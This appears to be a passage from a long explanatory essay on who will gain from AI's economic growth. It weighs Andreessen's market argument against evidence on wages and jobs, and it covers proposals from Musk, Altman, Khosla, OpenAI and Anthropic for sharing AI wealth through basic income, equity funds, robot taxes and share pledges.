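Andreessen made his fullest case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published in June 2023. An example shows how he thinks the gains would spread. Suppose an accounting firm spends $300, mostly on wages, to prepare a tax return, and AI cuts this to $100. Rival firms have the same AI, so competition pushes the price down towards $100. Each customer now has about $200 a year more to spend on other things, such as restaurant meals or dental work, and the restaurants and dentists hire more people. The remaining accountants each prepare three times as many returns, so employers compete for them and their pay rises. If the same thing happens across the economy, people get cheaper goods, better wages and new jobs.

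He accuses people who expect mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. His colleague David George made the same argument in May 2026, according to *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Farm machinery eliminated about a third of American employment in the early 20th century, and the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. After the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

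These examples are good evidence that economies create new work, although the bookkeepers who lost their jobs were not necessarily the people who became analysts. The gains can also reach workers very slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later caught up, but many early factory workers had died by then.

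Andreessen has been right about jobs so far. In May 2017 he called the fear of automation "a recurring panic" and said that America's real problem was a shortage of workers, according to Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Will Boost the Job Market, Says Marc Andreessen*. US unemployment was 4.3% that month and fell to about 3.5% before the pandemic.

### The conditions it needs

This view depends on competition forcing companies to pass their savings on to customers. Andreessen acknowledges this, since he expects AI companies to spread the benefits "assuming they have to function in a free market". The market has been very competitive so far. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But each new generation of the best models costs more to build, so fewer companies may be able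 to afford the next one, and a company without serious rivals could keep most of the savings.

The mechanism also works only if employers keep wanting to hire people. In 2014 Andreessen named two ways "this time is different" could be true: people might run out of new wants, or most of them might be unable to learn the new jobs. He left out a third possibility, that machines might do the new jobs too. He considered it in the 2023 essay and answered that the cycle would repeat, with entrepreneurs starting new industries and hiring as many people and as much AI as they could. That explains why output would grow, but not why entrepreneurs would hire people if AI were cheaper.

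If an AI system can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for 50 cents, nobody will pay a person more than that for it, unless they specifically want a person. Economists often reply, correctly, that people would still find some work even if AI were better at everything, because chips and electricity are limited and companies would use them where they earn most. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on. The usual example is horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, although the economy had grown enormously. An economist friend once told Andreessen that most people were like horses because they had only their manual labour to offer. He replied that people everywhere had far more potential than that. People can indeed do much that tractors can't, but they may not have the same advantage over AI.

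His claim about wages has a similar gap. He writes that pay depends on a worker's marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to a firm's output, and that technology raises this productivity. But technology can raise average output per worker without raising the value of an extra worker. A supermarket that installs self-service tills sells more per cashier but has less use for another cashier.

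Even with low wages, people could live well if prices fell far enough. Andreessen made this argument on a podcast in October 2025, according to *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor* (Burleigh, 2025). He said that if AI destroyed all the jobs, the result would be "hyper-deflation", and things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny. Whether lower prices would make up for lower pay depends on what people need to buy. Take a family that earns $60,000 a year and spends $20,000 of it on rent. If everything except rent becomes 90% cheaper, the family can keep its old standard of living for $24,000, so it gains overall as long as its pay falls by less than 60%. At Andreessen's penny prices, it would still need $20,004, nearly all of it for rent. If its pay falls to $12,000, it cannot cover the rent in either case.

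Rent is the obstacle to sharing AI's gains through cheap goods, because nobody can make more land where people want to live. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen suggested in July 2023 that American growth could reach 100% a year if AI replaced human labour. At that rate, the economy would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years with the same amount of land, and people with money would bid up the price of the best land. AI could relieve some of this pressure by making construction cheaper and by letting people sleep or work in self-driving cars on long commutes.

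Andreessen blames high prices for housing, education and health care on governments that stop those industries from adopting new technology. Regulation is part of the reason, since many cities ban apartment buildings on most of their land. But such rules often survive because residents benefit from them. *The Atlantic* reported that in 2022 Andreessen and his wife objected to a plan to allow apartment buildings in parts of Atherton, the rich Californian town where they lived.

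Licensing is another problem for his argument. In the 2025 podcast he reassured listeners that job losses would be slow because many American workers have licences, unions or civil service protection. He said that ChatGPT was already better than their doctor but "can't be your doctor". The rules that protect doctors' jobs also keep the price of seeing a doctor high, so people cannot have both the full protection and the full fall in prices.

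Andreessen also argued in a June 2014 tweet that innovation helps the poor more than the rich, because the poor spend more of their income on products. *Deep Thoughts with Marc Andreessen* (2014) ridiculed the tweet. The economist Xavier Jaravel tested a similar claim with scanner data from American shops between 2004 and 2015. He found that prices rose about two-thirds of a percentage point a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, mainly because companies introduced more new products for richer customers. AI could break this pattern if its main products are cheap tutoring and medical advice, which the poor often go without.

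### What companies mean by "democratizing" AI

Technology companies often promise to "democratize" AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the phrase the theme of a 2016 speech and used it to mean giving every person and organisation access to AI tools. Elizabeth Seger, Allan Dafoe and colleagues pointed out in *Democratising AI* (2023) that people use the word for four things: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, spreading its profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. A company can let more people use AI without doing any of the other three.

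Andreessen's case for wide access is fairly strong. He writes that the owner of a technology earns the most by selling it to as many customers as possible, and that greed is therefore enough to bring it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the money to make cheaper models. He also claims that customers capture most of the value. There is evidence for this from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers.

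The Tesla example also shows how wide use of a product can concentrate wealth among its owners. Many people bought the cars, and Musk became the richest man in the world, as Andreessen says. Even a small share of AI's gains could make a few owners extremely rich. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy and its owners kept 2%, they would receive $200 billion a year. That would not make anyone else poorer, provided that customers still had incomes, but it would give the owners more money to influence politics, which was Hawking's concern.

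Altman expressed a related worry in an August 2026 interview, warning that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI gives hundreds of millions of people a free chatbot, but they do not decide what the company builds.

### Musk's universal high income

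Musk was less optimistic at first. In November 2016 he told CNBC there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a universal basic income, and that he was not sure what else anyone would do (Morris, 2016). He called such an income necessary at a conference in Dubai three months later. The Basic Income Earth Network (2017), which promotes discussion of the policy, noted that he was predicting mass unemployment, not wishing for it, and that he feared people would lack meaning without work.

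By November 2023 Musk had changed his forecast from a universal basic income to a "universal high income" in a world where nobody needs a job (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*). In Paris in 2024 he added that there would be no shortage of goods or services, but he did not explain how the system would work (Fortune, 2025). In November 2025 he guessed that money would eventually "stop being relevant", and referred to science-fiction novels in which it does not exist. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI and robotics were the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living, and called them "the path to abundance for all" (Fortune, 2026).

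In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that money would become meaningless within ten years. He argued that people want money only to buy goods and services, so it would have no purpose once machines produced more of both than anyone could consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In September he repeated the claim and advised young people to study the arts, sciences and engineering so that they would know what to ask AI and robots (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*).

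Musk's prediction that money will disappear because machines can satisfy human wants conflicts with Andreessen's view that there will always be jobs because those wants are endless. If Andreessen is right, people will always want more than there is, and they will need money or something like it to decide who gets what. Some things will be scarce in any case. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* joked that everyone would live in a penthouse, but each building has only one top floor.

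Musk also wants the government to hand out money. On 17 April 2026 he posted on X that federal cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the post received more than 32 million views within hours. Musk claimed that the cheques would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods far more than the government increased the supply of money.

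The claim's arithmetic is correct. If the money supply grows by 20% and output by 50%, and people spend money at the same speed as before, prices fall by 20%. But the extra goods have to arrive at about the same time as the cheques. If unemployment came first, the government would be handing out money before there was much more to buy. And even if most prices fell, rents in popular cities could still rise.

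Musk's universal high income would cost $15.6 trillion a year if it paid every American adult $5,000 a month. That is around half of current American output. If output doubled, the same payments would take about a quarter of it, a large but conceivable share. Musk has not said what "high" means or who would pay. He told *The Economist* that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax" (*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*).

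If goods were practically free, nobody would need a cheque, so Musk's two proposals make sense together only if the cheques are for an earlier period, when AI has taken many jobs but money still matters. During that period, most people's living standards would depend on how much the government decided to collect and pay out. Hawking described this situation, and Musk would be among the owners who would have to agree to share or be outvoted.

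In January 2026 Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement. Fortune (2026) contrasted this advice with a Federal Reserve survey in which fewer than half of Americans could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings. If Musk is wrong about the timing, people who followed his advice could be poor in old age, while they would lose little by saving money they turned out not to need.

### Khosla's and Altman's answers

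Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, shares many of Musk's expectations. He told Fortune (2026) in March that AI would be able to do 80% of jobs from about 2030, and that most of the $15 trillion that Americans earn from work would "go away". He expected very low prices to make up for it. But those earnings also pay for most of what American companies sell, so if nothing replaced them, cheap goods would have far fewer buyers.

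Khosla thinks that spreading AI's gains to everyone requires a decision by governments. When Musk predicted in July that money would not matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In his essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), Khosla warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, especially in a democracy without strong policies. He wanted income redistribution and minimum living standards, and thought growth would make them affordable. He suggested that growth might rise from 2% to 5% a year, which would make the economy about twice as large after 25 years as it would be at 2%.

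He is confident that voters could insist on a share because, as he also told Fortune (2026), capitalism exists "by permission of democracy". The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is less sure. His paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores the possibility that human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that it breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome. Workers have often won concessions partly because employers needed them and strikes were expensive. If employers no longer needed them, workers would still have votes but would lose the threat of a strike.

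Altman contradicted Musk more directly, saying "I think money will still matter in ten years," according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). He thought AI was more likely to concentrate wealth than to spread it, and that lower costs would not guarantee a fair distribution. Khosla and Altman, who both stand to gain a great deal from AI, agree with Hawking that the outcome depends on how people choose to distribute the wealth.

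### What has happened to wages and jobs

The best evidence on older kinds of automation supports Hawking's view of the trend. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, divides American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, and estimates how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over. It attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in the groups' relative pay from 1980 to 2016 to this automation. Groups that had done routine work in industries that automated quickly fell behind. Weaker unions and import competition affected many of the same workers, and although the paper tries to account for this, the causes are hard to separate. The result still counts against Andreessen's statement that technology is not driving inequality.

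Generative AI could have a different effect, because in several experiments it helped the weakest workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by 34%, and the most experienced hardly at all. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

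The pattern did not hold when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser. They found no average effect on business results. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. AI may narrow the gaps between people who do the same well-defined task but still help those with better judgement more when the task is open-ended.

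Higher productivity also does not automatically raise pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but two years after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. They estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. Little of the rise in pay that Andreessen expects from higher productivity had appeared in Denmark by then, though this may change because wages often adjust slowly.

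The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford studied the payroll records of millions of Americans and found that, since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even when they compared jobs within the same firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Employment grew in entry-level jobs where AI mostly assists people, as George emphasised. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies could explain part of the decline, though the comparison within firms makes it less likely that they explain all of it.

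Lichtenberg lists several studies that found little effect on overall employment. In surveys used by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous three years. In April 2026 the Yale Budget Lab described a labour market of "stability". These results can be consistent with the Stanford study. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment removes only about 0.3% of all jobs, which would hardly show up in national statistics. The experiments with novices may therefore be misleading about inequality, because an assistant that makes beginners more productive doesn't help people who can't get hired.

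The findings are also becoming outdated quickly. In May 2026 Lichtenberg reported that AI agents completed only about 2.5% of projects to a professional's standard in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. In November Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the research on jobs and pay measured the effects of much weaker systems, so it cannot show what would happen if AI also did most new jobs. The economist Anton Korinek expects labour to become "optional for the economy" if companies succeed in building human-level AI. The labour economist David Autor thinks AI could restore middle-class work if people use it well, but he calls this a possibility, not a forecast.

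### Who uses AI and who owns it

AI has spread quickly but unevenly. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used it, according to a Census Bureau survey, and the share has since grown. In a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and that users already earned slightly more than others before ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in poorer ones.

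According to Slashdot, Andreessen said in 2015 that inequality was falling globally even though it was rising in the United States. He was right, but the trend may not last. Poorer countries have often grown by selling goods and services made with cheap labour, which becomes harder if AI and robots cost even less. But a free medical chatbot may help a village with no doctor more than it helps a city with many hospitals.

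Share ownership is much more concentrated than AI use. In 2025, the richest tenth of American households held about 87% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve. If rising share prices added $1 trillion to these holdings, the richest tenth would gain about $66,000 per household on average, and the poorer half about $150. These figures understate what ordinary workers own because they leave out workplace pension funds, which are spread somewhat more evenly. Still, a worker who uses a chatbot every day gains from a rise in its maker's share price only if they own some of the shares.

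Ordinary savers also had little chance to buy into some of the leading AI companies while they were growing fastest. Founders, employees and private investors owned most of Anthropic until its shares began trading in November 2026. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, went public on 12 June. The listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, Fortune (2026) reported. The day before, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had posted a video in which Musk talked about a future where AI and robots would provide for everyone. By late July, SpaceX's market value had fallen from a peak of $2.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, below its first trading price, so many people who bought shares after the listing had lost money. Musk still controlled more than 80% of the votes.

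## The view that AI's gains must be shared on purpose

Hawking said in 2015 that everyone could live well if the owners of the machines shared the wealth, but he did not explain how this would work. Signatories of the 2017 Asilomar principles agreed that the prosperity AI creates should reach everyone, but signing did not require them to give anything up. Other proposals from technology leaders are easier to judge because they specify a tax, a payment or a number of shares.

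### Gates's robot tax and the first calls for a basic income

In February 2017 Gates told Quartz that a factory worker who earns $50,000 pays income and payroll taxes, and that if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He wanted the money to pay for work that needs human empathy, such as caring for old people and teaching children with special needs. He also thought the tax could slow automation while communities adjusted.

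A single robot tax cannot do a good job of both replacing lost payroll tax and keeping workers employed. Suppose a robot would save a factory $10,000 a year before the robot tax. If the tax is $7,650 a year, equal to the payroll tax on a $50,000 job, the factory still buys the robot and the government recovers the lost revenue. If the tax is $15,000, the factory keeps the worker and the robot tax raises nothing.

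Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, objected that Gates had no good reason to single out robots, since airport check-in kiosks and word processors had also replaced workers. Later research partly supports both men. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that the best tax on robots would be positive but small, between 1% and 3.7%. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found that the American tax system takes at least 25% of the income from labour but, after the tax cuts of 2017, only about 5% of the income from equipment and software. Congress could therefore do some of what Gates wanted by closing that gap, without having to define what counts as a robot. South Korea did something similar in 2017 when it reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation.

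Altman was already interested in a basic income in January 2016, when he ran Y Combinator and advertised for a researcher to study it. He wrote that he was fairly confident some version would eventually exist nationally as technology eliminated jobs and created great wealth.

Zuckerberg gave a different reason in a speech at Harvard in May 2017. He said he had been able to start Facebook because he knew he would be fine if it failed, while people who have to support their families cannot take such risks. He wanted to explore a universal basic income as a cushion for trying new ideas, and said that "people like me should pay for it". Six weeks later he visited Alaska and praised its yearly dividend, partly because it was funded by oil revenue rather than higher taxes, but he did not say how a state without oil could fund one.

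### What happened when people received $1,000 a month

Altman's advertisement led to one of the largest American trials of regular cash payments. OpenResearch, a non-profit that he chaired, ran it with university economists, and he gave about $14 million of the $60 million it cost. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they enrolled, and their household incomes averaged just under $30,000.

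OpenResearch published the first results in July 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, so the payments still left them about $10,500 a year better off, though their partners also worked fewer hours. They spent about $310 more a month, mostly on food, rent and transport, and gave more to friends and relatives. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health or in the quality of people's jobs.

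Supporters of a basic income could point out that hardly anyone stopped working, and opponents could point out that the payments were meant to free people to find better jobs but had not led to any. Neither result is much of a guide to a world in which AI has taken the jobs, because the recipients lived in an ordinary labour market and knew the money would stop after three years. A trial with 1,000 recipients also cannot show how rents would change if everyone received the money, or how people would react to the taxes that paid for it.

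Before the results came out, Altman had already suggested an alternative, a "universal basic compute", on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to cancer research. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that he again favoured a share in what AI produces over a monthly cheque, because he thought people would want to feel that they owned part of the future.

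For anyone who sells their share, this is a cash payment of uncertain size. If a person's yearly allotment is 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for) at $10 per million, it is worth $1,000. If competition cuts the price to $1, it is worth $100, which is little help to someone whose rent has stayed the same. The allotment would keep its value only if the quantity rose as fast as the price fell. People who have a good use for an AI would benefit more, and they are likely to be people who are already well off.

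### Altman's sum of $13,500 a year

Altman's most detailed plan is still in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to do more and more of people's work and power to shift from labour to capital, so he proposed taxing capital to finance an American Equity Fund. Every company above a certain size would give the fund 2.5% of its market value each year in shares. Owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value each year in dollars, not counting buildings. The fund would distribute the shares and money to every citizen over 18.

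Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double, to a combined $160 trillion, and that the new taxes would reduce their value by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that amount would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, with roughly $8,500 in shares and $5,100 in cash.

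The arithmetic works, but it depends heavily on values doubling. At 2021 values, with the same 15% reduction, each adult would have received $6,800. The total is also enormous compared with existing taxes, since the whole federal government collected about $4 trillion in 2021. With the doubling, a couple whose house stood on land worth $200,000 would pay $5,000 and receive $27,200, a gain of $22,200. A widow in California with land worth $1 million would owe $25,000 and receive $13,600, and might have to sell.

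A growing company can pay people in shares even if it has not made a profit, which is an advantage over paying in cash. But people who need money will sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the economy. Altman's plan is better protected against this because people would receive new shares every year, and he wanted the law to stop them from selling or borrowing against their future payments. However, Congress would set the tax, so a later Congress could lower it.

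### The windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

*The Windfall Clause* (2020) proposed that companies sign a binding commitment, in advance, to donate part of any profits beyond what any company has ever earned. The paper, by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, most of them connected with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed an idea from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Signing would cost almost nothing at the time, because each company would think such profits unlikely, and it might win goodwill from staff and governments.

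In the paper's illustration, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's yearly output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that earns $2 trillion would owe 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion. That is about $25 for every person on Earth. Saudi Aramco would have owed less than $1 billion on its 2022 profit of about $161 billion, the largest ever made by a listed company.

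The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most. A company earning 2% of the world's output could afford any lawyer, move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or threaten to leave the country. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed how to write a contract that courts would uphold, but courts only help if the company still has reason to fear them. No leading AI company is known to have adopted such a clause.

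OpenAI adopted a comparable rule in 2019, when it set up its profit-making company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the non-profit. Later investors were to have lower caps. The rule was part of the company's legal structure, so it was more binding than a promise in a blog post.

The cap lasted six years. In May 2025 Altman told staff that it had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. That October OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares, after the attorneys-general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff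 and other investors held the rest.

A simplified case shows what the public gave up and gained. If investors had put in $10 billion in total, all with a cap of 100 times, they could have taken out at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap, while a 26% stake gives it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the foundation would have received $2 trillion under the cap, while a 26% stake gives it $780 billion, plus whatever the extra right is worth. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion. The foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI is only one of the world's great companies, but worse off if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company has ever been, which is the outcome the cap existed for.

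### OpenAI's ideas of April 2026

By 2026 the companies were addressing governments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, first published in April 2026, suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, whether or not they own shares. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI also suggested shifting taxes from wages towards capital, possibly with a tax on automated labour. Benefits would expand automatically when measures of job loss passed a set level, and employers would try a four-day week without cutting pay.

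OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide together how the wealth fund would get its first assets. Either taxpayers would buy the shares or the companies' owners would give them up. A fund that paid the market price would gain only if the shares did better than the market expected. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. It had received more than 400 responses by June.

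### Amodei's wage insurance and tax-funded income

In the June essay in which he asked for binding safety law, Amodei also described how the government should respond if AI took people's jobs. Governments normally hesitate to tax the rich heavily because they fear slowing growth. Amodei thought this trade-off might disappear if AI made growth easy and work scarce, since the main problem would then be sharing the gains.

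His first measures are meant to slow job losses. Wage insurance pays people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries, so a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 and now earns $40,000 as a receptionist would get $20,000 a year for some time. The United States has tried a smaller version, which paid older workers who lost jobs to imports half the difference. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the program's cost. But those workers had other jobs to go to, and people displaced by a general-purpose AI might not.

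Retention incentives are tax breaks for employers who do not lay people off. They waste some money because employers also claim them for staff they would have kept anyway. During the pandemic the American government lent small firms about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans if the firms kept paying their workers. David Autor and colleagues estimated that the programme cost between $169,000 and $258,000 for each job it saved for a year. The government designed it in a hurry, and a better programme would waste less. Amodei expects this kind of inefficiency and thinks the country should accept it, because AI would make the economy productive enough to afford it.

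If demand for labour fell permanently, he would move to long-term income support such as a universal basic income. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Under current American law, a higher capital gains tax would miss much of the new wealth, because people owe the tax only when they sell, and gains on shares they hold until death are never subject to it.

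The framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay sorts such measures by how bad unemployment gets. At around 5% unemployment, the company would support training grants, wage insurance and wider use of the government's existing index-fund accounts for children. At around 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment benefits. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, Anthropic wrote, the country would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income or a public wealth fund, though the company was less certain about what to do in that case.

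Five per cent is a strangely low starting point, since American unemployment has averaged more than that since 1948. Anthropic explained that rising unemployment during rapid growth would be a sign that many people were missing out. It also wanted governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income, because people may keep their jobs but be paid less.

Anthropic committed $350 million of its own, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for a fellowship that sends people early in their careers to help non-profits use AI. At least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). The fellows' salaries are a real benefit, and the free use of Claude also introduces several hundred charities to Anthropic's product.

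### A bill for half of the companies

That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in AI companies. Congress has not passed it. The bill differs from Altman's 2021 plan mostly in speed, since Altman's yearly tax of 2.5%, paid in shares, would take nearly three decades to transfer half of a company.

Investors would lose half of what they own, and people who expect that to happen again will not finance the next data centre. Norway's oil tax suggests that this problem can be solved. The state taxes oil profits at 78%, and companies keep drilling there, largely because it also bears a similar share of their costs through deductions. A government that took half of an AI company's value after private investors had carried all the risk would be offering a much worse deal.

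A public half-share would also give the government a reason to want AI companies to be profitable. The same government would have to decide whether to delay a dangerous model, and each delay would reduce the payments to its voters. Private owners already have this conflict between profit and safety, but they do not write the safety rules.

### Anthropic's fund, and whether its stockholders approved it

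Anthropic announced on Sunday 18 October that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers hurt by AI. The company compares the fund with the growing pay awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead.

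ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said roughly 20% of its shares would be dedicated to the public good. Only the 5% for the fund was new. The rest comes from the co-founders' older pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and from a programme in which Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity. Those donors, or the charities they choose, will decide where that money goes.

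Anthropic described the 5% as "subject to stockholder approval", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) still listed the approval as outstanding three days later. No report of a vote seems to have followed. But Anthropic wrote in its registration statement, filed on 26 October, that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), from a website built with Claude, compares the two documents and finds no mention of a vote in the registration statement.

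The stockholders probably approved the transfer in writing, which Delaware law allows without a meeting. Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by telling investors that it had issued shares it had no authority to issue. The fund therefore very likely has its shares, though outsiders can only infer the approval.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the details of the sale, including the offer price of $83. At that price, the shares were worth about $70 billion, 200 times what Anthropic committed in June. The 5% was based on the number of shares at the end of June. Anthropic has since sold roughly 1.4 billion new shares, so the fund's stake is now closer to 4.6%.

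Anthropic's board can add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. The price has to stay above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so a brief spike doesn't count. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones and the fund could end up with almost 15% of the company, though the board may also decide to add nothing.

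No money has left Anthropic so far. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the board decides what the fund gives and to whom until it approves other arrangements. When the fund gives shares to someone else, Anthropic's existing shareholders will each own a slightly smaller part of the business.

### Musk's promise to American children

Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public, according to *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share* (Nitzberg, 2026). Then, on 19 October, he promised to give each American child one of his own SpaceX shares in 2027 and said that more would follow. Political Wire's *Musk Will Give SpaceX Share to ‘Every Kid in America’* (2026) quotes his post in full.

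A share was worth about $150 at the time, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, valued the gift at nearly $11 billion, which is about 1% of the trillion-dollar fortune Musk had in June. The shares are Musk's own, so the gift costs other shareholders nothing.

Musk's plan is simpler than Anthropic's, and no board would choose the recipients. Michael and Susan Dell made a similar pledge in December 2025, promising $250 each to 25 million American children, to be paid into the new government investment accounts. Under the rules Anthropic described, those accounts accept only index funds, so Musk will need another way to deliver about 73 million SpaceX shares. His social media post gives neither an age limit nor a month for delivery. The plan is still only a promise, but every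 parent in the country will be able to check whether the shares arrive.

### What a stake would pay each person

If a company worth $1 trillion gives away 5% of its shares, the one-time gift is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. That is almost exactly the price of Musk's SpaceX share. If the public instead owns 50% of the company and pays out 5% of the stake's value each year, it distributes $25 billion annually, or about $74 per person. The total paid out exceeds the value of the gift after two years, and the payments continue.

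| | Company worth $1 trillion | Company worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% given away once, per American | $147 | $1,470 |
| 5% given away once, per person worldwide | $6 | $61 |
| 50% stake, per American per year | $74 | $735 |
| 50% stake, per person worldwide per year | $3 | $30 |

Growth helps a great deal, and would help more under Anthropic's rules. If the fund held 15% of a $10 trillion company, it could give each American about $4,400. Unlike a fixed sum, shares that pay out over time also protect people if AI becomes far more profitable than anyone expects.

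But none of these amounts would replace a wage. For a 50% stake earning the same 5% a year to pay $1,000 a month to each of 260 million American adults, the companies would have to be worth about $125 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed companies at the end of 2024. Owning part of a few AI developers would not bring in enough to support people without jobs, so a plan to do that would need to tax most of the economy, as Altman's did in 2021.

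The 5% payout is also optimistic for now. According to Zinner, Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and about $71 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September. That leaves little for dividends. The fund can raise cash by selling shares, but it then owns less of any later growth.

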